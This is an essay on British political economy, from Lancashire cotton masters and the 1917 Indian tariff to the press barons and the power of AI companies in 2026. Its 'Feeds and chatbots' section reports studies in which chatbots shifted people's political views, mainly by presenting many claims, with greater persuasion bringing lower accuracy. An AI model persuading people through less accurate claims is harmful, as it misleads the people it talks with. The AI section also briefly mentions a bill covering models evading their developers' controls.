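Cobden wanted political power for the middle class as well as cheap bread. Days before Peel's government fell, he proposed in a letter that Peel call an election and govern as the leader of the middle class. Peel declined, and Russell formed a government of Whig aristocrats.

Lancashire had too few seats for the cotton masters to govern. After 1832 it had 26 of the 658 seats in the Commons, so they would have held only 4 percent of the House even if they had won every one. Some sat for other places. Cobden represented Stockport in Cheshire, and Bright first represented the city of Durham. But businessmen of all kinds made up only about a quarter of the House in the 1850s.

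Very few cotton masters reached the cabinet. Cobden turned down the Board of Trade in 1859. Bright became its president in 1868, when cotton's share of exports had been falling for more than thirty years. Alfred Emmott, an Oldham spinner, held a minor cabinet post in 1914–15. The list would be a little longer if it included Peel and others whose families had left the mills, or manufacturers of wool and hosiery, but still short for an industry of this size.

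The masters did not always get the policies they wanted. In 1847, a year after repealing the Corn Laws, Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day, although Bright and most mill owners fought the bill. Some landowners enjoyed voting for it because the mill owners had pushed for repeal. Cobden's next cause, reforming the laws that kept great estates in one family, made little headway before he died in 1865.

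The masters were also divided. In 1857 Cobden brought down Lord Palmerston's government over a war with China, and Palmerston called an election. Manchester voted out Bright, who had also opposed the war, and one of the city's two new MPs was a cotton manufacturer. When mill workers gained the vote, the masters could not count on their support either. Many Lancashire masters were Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England. Fleming's *Lancashire Conservatives, Tariff Reform and Indian Responsible Government* cites the historian Peter Clarke's finding that loyalty to that Church drew much of the urban working class to the Conservatives.

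### Anderson and Nairn against Thompson

Perry Anderson and Tom Nairn, two Marxist writers, argued in the *New Left Review* in 1964 that Britain's industrialists never took power from the landed class. Anderson's essay *Origins of the Present Crisis* traces this to the timing of England's revolution, which came in the 1640s, before the country had an industrial middle class. The landowners who prevailed were already running their estates for profit, so the manufacturers who came later had no feudal state to overthrow. The French Revolution and their own workers frightened the manufacturers into an alliance with the aristocracy. They won the Reform Act of 1832 and the repeal of the Corn Laws, then stopped challenging the aristocracy and copied its manners. Anderson and Nairn blamed this for much that they disliked in modern Britain, including its old-fashioned institutions and the caution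 of its labour movement.

In 1863 Cobden complained that manufacturers and merchants seemed to want riches only so that they could "prostrate themselves at the feet of feudalism".

The historian E. P. Thompson (not F. M. L. Thompson, who wrote about landed estates) replied in *The Peculiarities of the English* (1965). He accused Anderson and Nairn of measuring England against an idealised version of France, in which a rising class seizes the state. He argued that English landowners had been capitalists since at least the eighteenth century, so manufacturers did not need to replace them. They needed only to make the landowners change particular policies, and to clear out the clique of office-holders and pensioners who lived off the state before 1832. He also thought that Anderson and Nairn treated a class as if it were one person with a single plan and state of mind.

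Marx partly supports Thompson's view. In 1852 he called the Whigs the "aristocratic representatives of the bourgeoisie" and said they kept government office for themselves, in return granting the middle class concessions that had become unavoidable.

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides count different kinds of power. Anderson and Nairn are right about who held office. Thompson is more convincing on trade policy, since landowners with coal seams and railway shares had fewer reasons to resist the manufacturers. But the ten-hour law and the failure of land reform show that manufacturers could lose when landowners' interests or sympathies lay elsewhere. In 1987 Anderson shifted his emphasis, arguing that the City of London's bankers and merchants, not the industrialists, had become the dominant part of British capitalism. That argument fits the end of Lancashire's power in India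 fairly well.

### Lancashire and the Indian tariff

The first successful steam-powered cotton mills in Bombay opened in the 1850s. Lancashire engineering firms sold them their machines, and later equipped many of Japan's mills. Because Britain ruled India, Lancashire's cotton masters could ask London to remove a tariff there, which they could not do for tariffs in France or the United States.

The Indian government raised its tariffs after the uprising of 1857 because it needed money. Under pressure from Lancashire it then lowered them, and in 1882 it abolished nearly all of them, as Arthi, Lampe and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Impact of Interwar Protection*. When it needed revenue in 1894, it brought back a general tariff of 5 percent and imposed an excise, a tax on domestic production, on Indian mills so that they would gain no advantage. Lancashire still objected, and Hansard records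 Sir Henry James, a barrister who sat for Bury, interrupting the Commons' business to protest. He lost the vote in February 1895, but the following year a new government lowered the duty on cloth to 3.5 percent, with an excise to match. India Environment Portal's *A passage to India through trade* (1992) calls the excise a symbol of British imperialism that Indian nationalists repeatedly raised.

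The table shows the rates on cotton cloth. Yarn had separate rates. Arthi and colleagues write that Indian yarn also paid the excise after 1896, but in his 1916 budget speech India's finance member described yarn of all kinds as free of duty (Hansard, 1917).

| Date | Duty on British cloth | Duty on Japanese cloth | Excise on Indian mill cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1882 | None | None | None |
| 1896 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
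| 1917 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 1921 | 11% | 11% | 3.5% |
| 1926 | 11% | 11% | None |
| April 1930 | 15% | 20% | None |
| September 1931 | 25% | 31.25% | None |
| June 1933 | 25% | 75% | None |
| January 1934 | 25% | 50%, with a quota | None |

### The bargain of 1917

In 1916 India raised its general tariff to 7.5 percent to help pay for the First World War but left the cotton duty unchanged. Indian nationalists objected to the exception. Later that year Austen Chamberlain, the minister responsible for India, asked the Indian government for £100 million towards the war. It agreed after London let it raise the duty on cotton cloth to 7.5 percent without raising the excise on Indian-made cloth. This gave Indian mills an advantage of four percentage points over Lancashire.

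The cotton trade protested at once. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce voted unanimously to ask for a delay, according to Hansard (1917), and unions with about 400,000 members joined the employers. But the government had tied the duty to the gift, so an MP who voted for Lancashire seemed to be voting against £100 million and against the Indian army. Chamberlain opened the debate on 14 March with a long account of Indian soldiers' service, and reminded the House that men from India had made up nearly a third of the British forces in France in the winter of 1914.

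The government won by 265 votes to 125, and The Spectator (1917) noted that the 125 included the Irish Nationalists. The magazine granted that Lancashire had good arguments, but wrote that "no county and no trade can be allowed a free veto" over the rest of the Empire. Ministers promised to reconsider the duties after the war, but India then raised them again.

Clive Dewey, in a 1978 essay that Arthi and colleagues draw on, attributes the defeat of the Lancashire lobby mainly to the war. The Indian government needed money quickly, and customs duties were the easiest source. They brought in 5 percent of its revenue in 1870–71 and 20 percent between 1916 and 1920. Dewey also described a "landslip in official attitudes to protection". Officials who had believed in free trade now wanted India to have its own industries for the next war, and Chamberlain had inherited from his father a belief in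 tariffs that favoured the Empire. Indian politicians could also point to the soldiers and money their country had provided when they asked for self-government.

Indian mill owners profited from the change, but there is little sign that they brought it about. A week after the vote, Chamberlain told the Commons that he knew of no Indian chamber of commerce or public body that had asked for the higher duty, according to Hansard (1917). Their representatives may well have preferred to leave the matter to politicians, whose grievance the whole country shared. The mill owners were more visible in 1927, when their protests won a minimum duty on imported yarn. Gandhi tried that year to bring them into his campaign for Indian self-sufficiency, but failed.

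The 1917 decision settled only one Indian tariff rate, though Fleming writes that Britain let India set its own tariffs that year and dates the end of Lancashire's influence to it. The general rule came from a parliamentary committee in 1919, which warned that nothing was more likely to damage relations with India than the belief that London ran India's tariffs to benefit British trade. In 1921 the British government accepted that it should normally stay out when the Indian government and legislature agreed. This was only a convention, and Indian historians have argued that London kept considerable control, but Lancashire did not get its old privilege back.

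### How much the tariff cost

British cotton exports to India fell from 3,000 million yards in 1913 to 145 million in 1939. Dewey argued that the tariffs drove Lancashire out of its largest market. The economic historian Susan Wolcott estimated in 1991 that the rise in the duty from 11 to 25 percent caused 82 percent of the fall in Indian demand for British cloth.

Arthi and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used figures on India's imports of 114 kinds of goods from 42 countries between 1923 and 1938 to estimate what India would have bought without the higher tariffs. The tariffs reduced imports overall by around 10 percent, but they raised imports of British cotton cloth by roughly half, because Japanese cloth was taxed much more heavily. Wolcott had looked only at British goods and so could not see this effect. But Arthi and colleagues' data begin in 1923, after the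 first increases, when all foreign cloth was taxed at the same rate and only Indian mills gained. Both studies could be right about different years. Lancashire was also hurt by boycotts of foreign cloth, which Gandhi led from 1920, and by the fall of the Japanese yen after December 1931. Japan overtook Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth in 1933.

If Arthi and colleagues are right, Lancashire needed help against Japanese competition in the 1930s far more than it needed the free trade it had demanded for a century. It got some help, but Indian politicians and British ministers decided how much. India's 1930 tariff included a minimum duty on plain cloth from every country, because the Indian legislature would not have passed a law that simply favoured Britain.

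### What kept the cotton masters' gains alive

The economic historians P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins see the defeat of 1917 as a sign that manufacturers, and provincial politics generally, were losing influence in London. Fleming's article contrasts this view with Andrew Muldoon's argument that Lancashire still mattered to the Conservatives because it helped show that they spoke for the whole nation. There is evidence for both views. Austen Chamberlain worried when the party formed a cabinet in 1924 without anyone from Lancashire, but the man he missed was the Earl of Derby, a great landowner. In the early 1930s ministers courted the county's cotton manufacturers over plans for Indian self-government, but offered only weak concessions. Winston Churchill urged the Manchester Chamber of Commerce in 1934 to demand stronger safeguards for British trade. It refused, and only about thirty members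 dissented, according to The Spectator's *Lancashire and India* (1934).

Free trade in grain lasted much longer than the privilege in India. Britain did not put a lasting duty back on foreign wheat until 1932. The League had closed down long before, but by 1900 millions of voters were ready to defend cheap bread. In December 1912, Derby warned his party that its plans for tariffs on food were losing it hundreds of supporters in Lancashire, and within weeks its leader had backed away from the plans. The privilege in India had no such support outside the cotton towns. Indian mills, Indian taxpayers and the British war effort all stood to gain from a higher Indian tariff, and the mill owners, who held almost no offices, could do little except send a deputation.

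If power follows the productive asset, the owners of an industry with half of Britain's exports should have ended up governing, but they did not come close. The view that incumbents decide fits 1846 better, since the landed class gave up one law but kept control of the cabinet for another generation. For 1917, it is hard to tell which of the last two views applies. The state overruled a rich industry for its own reasons, but it did so because it needed India's money and soldiers. The government had also postponed the general election until the end of the war, so it had less to fear from Lancashire's voters than its predecessors had.

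## Whether reaching millions of readers is power: the press barons

The cotton masters had to win over a Parliament in which they held few seats. The press barons also held few, but they could address voters every morning without a politician's permission. Historians dispute whether this gave them power over governments. A newspaper owner may change how his readers vote, or he may only convince ministers that he could, which can give him influence even if readers ignore his politics.

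### How a newspaper came to sell a million copies

According to *The Emergence of the Press Baron as Literary Villain in English Letters* (Lonsdale, 2013), the *Daily Telegraph* was the world's best-selling newspaper in 1877, with sales of fewer than 250,000 copies a day. Alfred Harmsworth, later Lord Northcliffe, launched the *Daily Mail* in 1896 at a halfpenny, half the *Telegraph*'s price. Within a few years it was selling a million copies a day.

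The conditions for a mass-market newspaper had been in place for some time. Parliament abolished the stamp duty on newspapers in 1855, and The Conversation counts 492 new titles in the next six years. Rotary presses, which print from curved plates onto a continuous roll of paper, were much faster than presses that took single sheets, and wood-pulp paper was cheaper than rag paper. Trains delivered the newspapers overnight, and from 1900 Harmsworth also printed the *Mail* in Manchester. Compulsory schooling had produced millions of new readers, and he gave them short articles, bold headlines and photographs.

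Advertisers paid for much of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paper costs 600 a day to write and set in type. Each thousand copies cost 3 to print and deliver, and bring in 2 from readers and 2 from advertisers. The paper earns 1 on each thousand copies, so it loses money until it sells 600,000 a day. At a million, it makes a profit of 400. Small papers could not compete on these terms, and a few owners came to dominate.

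By 1910 Northcliffe's papers together sold 11 million copies a week. He had also bought *The Times* in 1908, which ministers and foreign governments read. By 1914 he controlled roughly 40 percent of morning circulation and 45 percent of evening circulation, according to J. Lee Thompson, in *Fleet Street Colossus*. (He is not the Thompson who wrote about landed estates, nor the one who answered Anderson and Nairn.)

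Parties had often paid for newspapers' printing equipment, which gave them some control over what the papers printed. Northcliffe was too rich to need their money. The Conservative prime minister Arthur Balfour made him a baronet in 1904 and a peer the following year, but these honours did not bind him to the party.

### Northcliffe and the fall of Asquith

In the spring of 1915 Northcliffe's papers campaigned over the army's shortage of high-explosive shells. On 21 May the *Daily Mail* blamed Lord Kitchener, the war secretary and a national hero. Sales and advertising plunged, and members of the Stock Exchange burned copies of the paper. Kitchener kept his post, as The Spectator (1918) later pointed out, though responsibility for munitions went to a new ministry under David Lloyd George. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had already agreed to a coalition with the Conservatives before the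 article appeared. But in Winston Churchill's view, the public believed the press attacks had brought down the old government, and this made Northcliffe feel very powerful.

Asquith himself lost office in December 1916. Lloyd George, by then war secretary, wanted to chair a small committee that would run the war. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, and Edward Carson, who led the Ulster Unionists, supported him. Asquith accepted a version of the plan on 3 December. The next morning a leading article in *The Times* presented it as a defeat for him. He wrote to Lloyd George that he could not go on unless someone corrected the impression that he was now an "irresponsible spectator of the War". He then withdrew his agreement, tried and failed to form a new government, and resigned on 5 December.

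J. Lee Thompson thinks the article was decisive because Asquith believed that Northcliffe had written it with Lloyd George's help. There is good evidence that it angered Asquith. Edwin Montagu, a minister who was trying to make peace between Asquith and Lloyd George, listed it first among the reasons Asquith changed his mind, and Asquith told a Liberal meeting on 8 December that it had helped bring on the crisis. But Asquith was wrong about who wrote it. Geoffrey Robinson, the editor of *The Times*, did so after talking to Carson, though Northcliffe probably approved it. Northcliffe had been on bad terms with Lloyd George for much of the autumn, and the plotters had kept Northcliffe out of their inner circle during November.

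Asquith also had reasons to resist that had nothing to do with newspapers, including Liberal ministers urging him not to give in. Mulhall's *A very British Coup* describes how three leading Conservatives he was counting on told him on 5 December that they would not stay if Lloyd George and Bonar Law left. Asquith depended on Conservative votes, so he could not survive that. *Asquith, Lloyd George, and the struggle for the premiership in December 1916* (2017) explains his fall without mentioning Northcliffe. Asquith had brought Conservatives into his coalition but kept the key posts for Liberals, so few Conservatives felt any loyalty to him.

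Within a fortnight, The Spectator (1916) was asking whether Asquith had exaggerated the press's part in his fall. McEwen (1978), in *The Press and the Fall of Asquith*, notes that it is still unclear what happened when Asquith met Lloyd George on 3 December, so nobody can be sure how badly the newspaper article misrepresented their deal. The article probably affected when and how Asquith fell, much as the potato blight affected when the Corn Laws were repealed, but the Conservative leaders decided whether he could stay in office.

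Northcliffe gained little when Lloyd George became prime minister. To form a government, Lloyd George had to assure leading Conservatives that he would not offer Northcliffe a post. Two of Northcliffe's papers urged Lloyd George to leave out Balfour and Lord Robert Cecil, but both men got posts, according to J. Lee Thompson.

### The campaign against Baldwin

Stanley Baldwin led the Conservatives to defeat in the election of May 1929. A month later Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the *Daily Express*, launched what he called an Empire Crusade, a campaign for Britain to tax foreign food and goods and trade freely with its Empire. According to Gossel's *The Impact of Mass Media*, Beaverbrook's supporters issued 275,000 copies of a pamphlet, and 250,000 people enrolled within three months. In February 1930 Beaverbrook founded the United Empire Party. This won him the full support of Lord Rothermere,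 Northcliffe's younger brother, whose *Daily Mail* sold about 1.9 million copies a day. The *Express* sold about 1.6 million.

Baldwin took the threat seriously enough to negotiate. In March he agreed to hold a referendum on food taxes if the Conservatives returned to office. In May a Conservative who backed the Crusade won a by-election in Fulham, and the party's chairman resigned three weeks later. Much of the Crusade's strength came from party members who already disliked Baldwin and now had two mass-circulation newspapers on their side.

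Rothermere then gave Baldwin a way out by writing a letter that seemed to demand a veto over the party's policies and choice of ministers. In June Baldwin read from it to a meeting of Conservative MPs, and the argument began to shift from tariffs to whether newspaper owners should choose a party's leaders. On 30 October a larger party meeting backed Baldwin by 462 votes to 116. The same day a Crusade candidate beat the official Conservative in South Paddington by 941 votes.

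The contest in Westminster St George's, one of the safest Conservative seats in the country, settled the matter in March 1931. Labour and the Liberals did not stand, so voters chose between Duff Cooper, Baldwin's candidate, and Sir Ernest Petter, a manufacturer backed by the two barons. Shortly before the poll, Baldwin said in a speech that the barons wanted "power without responsibility – the prerogative of the harlot throughout the ages". According to the Kipling Society, his cousin Rudyard Kipling had coined the first three words in a 1916 conversation with Beaverbrook. Cooper won by more than 5,000 votes. The Kipling Society credits Baldwin's speech with changing the course of the contest, but Gossel thinks people have consistently overrated the speech.

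Baldwin also attacked Rothermere's claim to have saved the Conservatives in the election of 1924. Days before the vote, the *Mail* had published the Zinoviev letter, forged orders from Moscow to British communists. Baldwin read out a letter from the *Mail*'s former editor, who said that Rothermere had agreed only very reluctantly to support the party. *The Spectator* added that Rothermere had known nothing of the Zinoviev letter until it was in print. Labour lost the election, but its vote rose by about a million, which is evidence against the idea that the forgery frightened its supporters away.

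The barons did better on policy. In February 1932 a mostly Conservative government introduced import duties on many goods, including some foreign food. Beaverbrook congratulated the chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, who replied that he was reaping what many others had sown. Gossel gives the Crusade some of the credit for changing the party's mind. But industrialists and even trade union leaders had begun to abandon free trade in 1930 as the slump deepened, so the campaign probably hastened a change that was already likely. Beaverbrook did not get the free trade within the Empire he had asked for, partly because Canada's prime minister rejected it.

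Baldwin's phrase became the title of a well-known history of the British press by James Curran and Jean Seaton. Curran argues there that the barons were less exceptional than their reputation suggests. Earlier owners had also used newspapers for propaganda, often on behalf of a party that helped to pay for them. The barons' income from sales and advertising freed newspapers from the parties, and they gave more space to entertainment and less to politics. This helps explain why Beaverbrook and Rothermere lost, since many people who bought the *Mail* or the *Express* wanted the sport, the crime stories and the competitions. But the scale was new, and Baldwin was the first party leader to face two men who together sold 3.5 million newspapers a day.

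### How many votes a newspaper can change

Nobody polled the voters of Westminster St George's, so no one can tell how many of them the *Mail* and the *Express* persuaded. The best British evidence comes from *The Sun*, Rupert Murdoch's tabloid. It claimed credit for the Conservative victory of 1992, though Murdoch later denied that it had such influence. In March 1997, at the start of the next election campaign, the paper endorsed Labour.

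Simply comparing *Sun* readers with other people would prove little about the paper's influence, because readers tend to choose newspapers that agree with them and newspapers tend to follow their readers. Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power*, used a survey that interviewed the same people four times between 1992 and 1996 and again after the 1997 election. They could therefore tell who was reading *The Sun*, or one of three smaller papers that also switched to Labour, before anyone knew about the change.

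| | Voted Labour in 1992 | Voted Labour in 1997 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 readers of papers that switched | 38.9% | 58.3% | +19.4 |
| 1,382 other voters | 32.2% | 43.0% | +10.8 |

Labour gained 8.6 points more among readers of the papers that switched. When Ladd and Lenz compared people with similar past votes, opinions and backgrounds, the estimate rose to between about 10 and 14 points. Among the 102 people who said at every interview that they read one of these papers, estimates ranged from 13 to 26 points, but they are less precise because the group is so small. An earlier study by Pippa Norris and colleagues found no effect, but its first interviews took place after the newspapers had declared their support, so it would have missed anyone the papers persuaded straight away.

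The effect on the country was much smaller. The 211 readers were 13 percent of the voters in the sample, so a shift of 8.6 points among them comes to just over 1 percent of all votes. *It's The Sun Wot Won It* (Reeves, McKee and Stuckler, 2015) estimates that *The Sun* brought Labour about 525,000 votes in 1997, or roughly 2 percent of the total. Labour beat the Conservatives by more than 12 points that year and would have won easily without those votes. When *The Sun* returned to the Conservatives in 2010, it brought them about 550,000 extra votes. That may have mattered, because they finished 20 seats short of a majority.

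Reeves and colleagues found no change in readers' underlying political views. Newspapers may be better at telling readers which party suits them than at changing their views. Longer exposure may have more effect. Many people on Merseyside have refused to buy *The Sun* since it printed false stories about the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster, and attitudes to the European Union there became more favourable than in comparable parts of northern England.

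What Murdoch reportedly got for his 1997 endorsement is better evidence of his power than the votes it moved. Ladd and Lenz cite reports that Labour's leader, Tony Blair, had reassured Murdoch about his views on Europe and promised friendly regulation of the media. If the reports are right, Murdoch got what he wanted before the endorsement had changed any votes, and from a man who was going to win anyway.

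### Radio, television and the loss of the advertisers

Northcliffe saw the possibilities of radio early. In June 1920 his *Daily Mail* paid for the soprano Nellie Melba to sing from a transmitter in Chelmsford, and listeners heard her across Europe. But nobody in Britain could broadcast without a licence from the Post Office, which soon stopped the Chelmsford concerts, saying they interfered with other signals. In 1922 it licensed a single British Broadcasting Company, owned by radio manufacturers. On 1 January 1927 the government replaced it with a public corporation, the BBC, which was funded by a fee from listeners and carried no advertising.

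Newspaper owners did not get a station, but they bargained hard to protect their trade. The BBC could not broadcast news before seven in the evening, and it had to buy its news from the agencies that supplied the papers. During the general strike of May 1926, which stopped most newspapers, the BBC broadcast several bulletins a day. The restrictions returned afterwards, and the BBC got them relaxed only gradually before the Second World War.

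Radio also let politicians reach voters without the barons' newspapers. In the 1924 election Baldwin broadcast from a studio in a conversational tone, while his Labour rival, Ramsay MacDonald, let the BBC relay a speech to a noisy public meeting. By 1939 there were about nine million licensed sets. The state took control of radio within a few years because wavelengths were scarce and the Post Office already controlled them, whereas no British government had comparable control over printing presses.

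Some newspaper owners moved into television when Parliament allowed a commercial channel, which opened in 1955. The company that published the *Daily Mail*, by then under Rothermere's son, took a large share in one of the first stations. It sold most of that share in 1956 after heavy early losses, shortly before the station became very profitable. Roy Thomson, a Canadian who owned *The Scotsman*, won the licence for central Scotland and made a fortune from it. Beaverbrook stayed out of television. Murdoch started the satellite service Sky in 1989.

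These owners could make money from television but could not campaign on it, because British law required broadcasters to be impartial. Ponsford (2021) notes in *Four men own Britain's news media. Is that a problem for democracy?* that similar rules still bind broadcasters, so newspapers remain a better tool for an owner with political aims. American cable channels have no such rule. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that Murdoch's Fox News raised the Republican vote share in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where cable companies offered it.

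Online advertising then cut newspapers' advertising income in a way that television had not. In the invented example, a paper earned 1 on each thousand copies because advertisers paid 2. If they pay only 1, it earns nothing on each thousand and loses 600 a day however many copies it sells. National newspapers in Britain sold about 21 million copies in 2000, counting daily and Sunday sales together, and fewer than seven million by 2021. The *Telegraph* group sold for £665 million in 2004 and was worth about £200 million by 2019. Much of the advertising money went to Google and to Meta, the owner of Facebook. Murdoch had tried to enter the same business in 2005 by buying the social network MySpace for $580 million, but he sold it six years later for about $35 million.

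### Feeds and chatbots

The owner of a social network decides how to rank the posts that other people write. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether this ranking affects how users feel about the opposing political party. They recruited 1,256 users of the network X during the 2024 American election campaign and, with their consent, used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days. Users who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party felt warmer towards it, and those who saw more felt colder. The shift was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as American opinion had changed in three years.

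In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment, published in 2026, with almost 5,000 American users of X. For seven weeks they assigned each person either to the feed that X's algorithm selects or to a chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize the issues that Republicans stress. Those who switched away from it did not shift back, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing afterward. Neither switch affected which party people identified with. Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had also found that three months without the algorithmic feed hardly changed anyone's politics, but they tested only the effect of leaving it.

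A press baron's bias appeared on the front page, where Baldwin could quote it. Each user of a social media feed sees a different selection, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the owner has changed the ranking. Elon Musk, who bought X in 2022, also spends heavily on elections, so a political rival would have good reason to ask whether he has changed X's ranking.

A chatbot can argue with each person individually. In three experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. A conversation changed people's opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message of about 200 words did, and 36 to 42 percent of the change remained a month later. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting many facts and claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

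In the same year, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. In the United States, 2,306 people took part before the 2024 vote. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.

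These are changes in the views people gave researchers, while Ladd and Lenz measured how people said they had voted. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will probably vote as before. The participants had also agreed to talk politics with a machine for several minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. To use a chatbot this way, an owner would need people to consult it about politics of their own accord, just as people already bought the *Mail* for its news and competitions.

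Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading company's model from 2024. If that holds for newer systems, owning the best model will matter less for persuasion than owning the service people already use. Similarly, Northcliffe's rivals could buy the same presses more easily than they could win over his million readers.

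### What the barons got for their readers

All three barons held government posts, but only during the world wars and only when a prime minister chose to appoint them.

| Owner | Posts | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| Northcliffe | Head of the British war mission to the United States, 1917; director of propaganda in enemy countries, 1918 | Lloyd George |
| Rothermere | Air minister, 1917–18 | Lloyd George |
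| Beaverbrook | Minister of information, 1918 | Lloyd George |
| Beaverbrook | Minister of aircraft production, then other posts, 1940–45 | Churchill |

Lloyd George sent Northcliffe to America partly to keep him quiet. Beaverbrook got his posts in the Second World War more through his long friendship with Churchill than through owning the *Express*.

Northcliffe came closest to having a veto in disputes over who led the army. Lloyd George, the prime minister, wanted to replace Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the army in France, but J. Lee Thompson argues that support for Haig in Northcliffe's papers helped make this politically impossible in 1917. Northcliffe then turned against Sir William Robertson, the head of the army in London, whom Lloyd George also wanted to dismiss. This made matters worse for Lloyd George, who complained that everyone would now think he was obeying Northcliffe,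 but he replaced Robertson a few days later.

Northcliffe's influence depended on how much Lloyd George needed him. Lloyd George had split his own party and governed with Conservatives who distrusted him, so friendly newspapers were one of his few sources of support. In October 1918 his allies bought the *Daily Chronicle*, which had hired a general who had publicly accused him of misleading Parliament. *Lloyd George's Acquisition of the Daily Chronicle in 1918* suggests that he had learned from Northcliffe's example. Victory in the war and a landslide in the December election made his position secure. He refused Northcliffe a part in the peace negotiations, and in 1919 mocked his "diseased vanity" in the House of Commons.

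The barons had influence mostly in quarrels within or between parties, and most of all when a leader was weak. Northcliffe fits the view that power comes from being needed better than the view that power follows the productive asset, since newspapers never produced more than a small part of the country's income. Incumbents also absorbed the barons by giving them titles, and gave up little in doing so. But a title did not make Northcliffe obedient, and Conservative leaders regained control of their party in 1931 by beating Beaverbrook and Rothermere in an election.

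Later owners also struggled to remove a prime minister. In May 1968 Cecil King, Northcliffe's nephew and the chairman of the company that owned the *Daily Mirror*, used the paper's front page to call for Harold Wilson to go. The company's board dismissed King within three weeks, and Wilson stayed in office for another two years.

Newspaper owners' access to ministers has lasted better than their readership. Between July 2019 and September 2020, ministers met three newspaper owners or their representatives more often than they met all the rest of the British media, according to Ponsford. Murdoch's company had 40 of those meetings. By then, sales of national newspapers had fallen by about two thirds in twenty years.

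## Who holds power over AI in 2026, and which view that fits

In 1910 Northcliffe's newspapers sold about 11 million copies a week. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than 900 million weekly users, according to The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*. The leaders of AI companies have a far bigger audience and much more money than the press barons had. But like the barons, they have held office only when someone in power appointed them. Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI, ran a cost-cutting programme for President Trump for about four months in 2025, then left and quarrelled with him in public. David Sacks, a technology investor, became Trump's adviser on AI the same year.

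### How the AI tycoons compare with Ford

The Economist compared today's AI leaders with the American tycoons of the past 150 years. It looked at 11 waves of technology, from railways to the internet, and for each picked the five people who did most to control and spread it. It rated them on their personal wealth, their companies' peak revenue, workforce and market value, and how firmly they controlled those companies. It scaled the figures to the economy or population of the time. The control ratings were subjective, and the data on many early fortunes were poor.

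Henry Ford came first. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune worth about 1.5 percent of American GDP, but Ford's family owned all of a company that employed about 0.15 percent of the population in 1925, equivalent to about half a million people today. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came fourth, Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta eleventh. Musk owed his place mostly to cars and rockets, and Zuckerberg to social media. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, all came in the lower half. Their organisations employ few people, and none of them has Ford's control. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a few days in 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis reports to a boss at Google.

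Power over a company does not always bring power over a government. Ford ran for the Senate in 1918 and lost, and in 1941 he had to recognise a trade union he had fought for years. But Andrew Mellon, a banker and industrialist on the same list, was treasury secretary for more than a decade while still running his business empire. The ranking also compares the peaks of finished careers with companies that are still growing, and The Economist accepts that the AI leaders may be many years from the height of their power.

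### Anthropic's listing and its draft law

Anthropic has grown a great deal since that ranking. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. That is more than 5 percent of what the American economy produces in a year. The buyers got only about a twentieth of the company. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish regular accounts and answer to the federal regulator of the stock market.

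A month before the sale, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test companies and their models. The companies could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found. The bill would also override some state laws.

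Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company on the defensive. Anthropic answered that the bill contained proposals it had promoted to lawmakers since June. But within four days of the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of the text.

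Like Samuel Insull, who proposed state electricity commissions, Anthropic was willing to accept some regulation to avoid rules it liked less. Anthropic clearly has influence, since few groups can get a bill of their own in front of members of Congress. It could not keep its preferred terms once its critics had read them, though some of them may still end up in a law.

OpenAI tried to set rules without Congress. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science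 officer, offered to collaborate but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

The choice of measure matters because it decides which company reaches a limit first, but enforcement is a bigger problem. An agreement among AI companies would have the same weakness as the American railway pools, whose members cheated, and any company that didn't join could carry on as before. Unless governments back the limits, each company will be able to block only its own models.

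### What the election money bought

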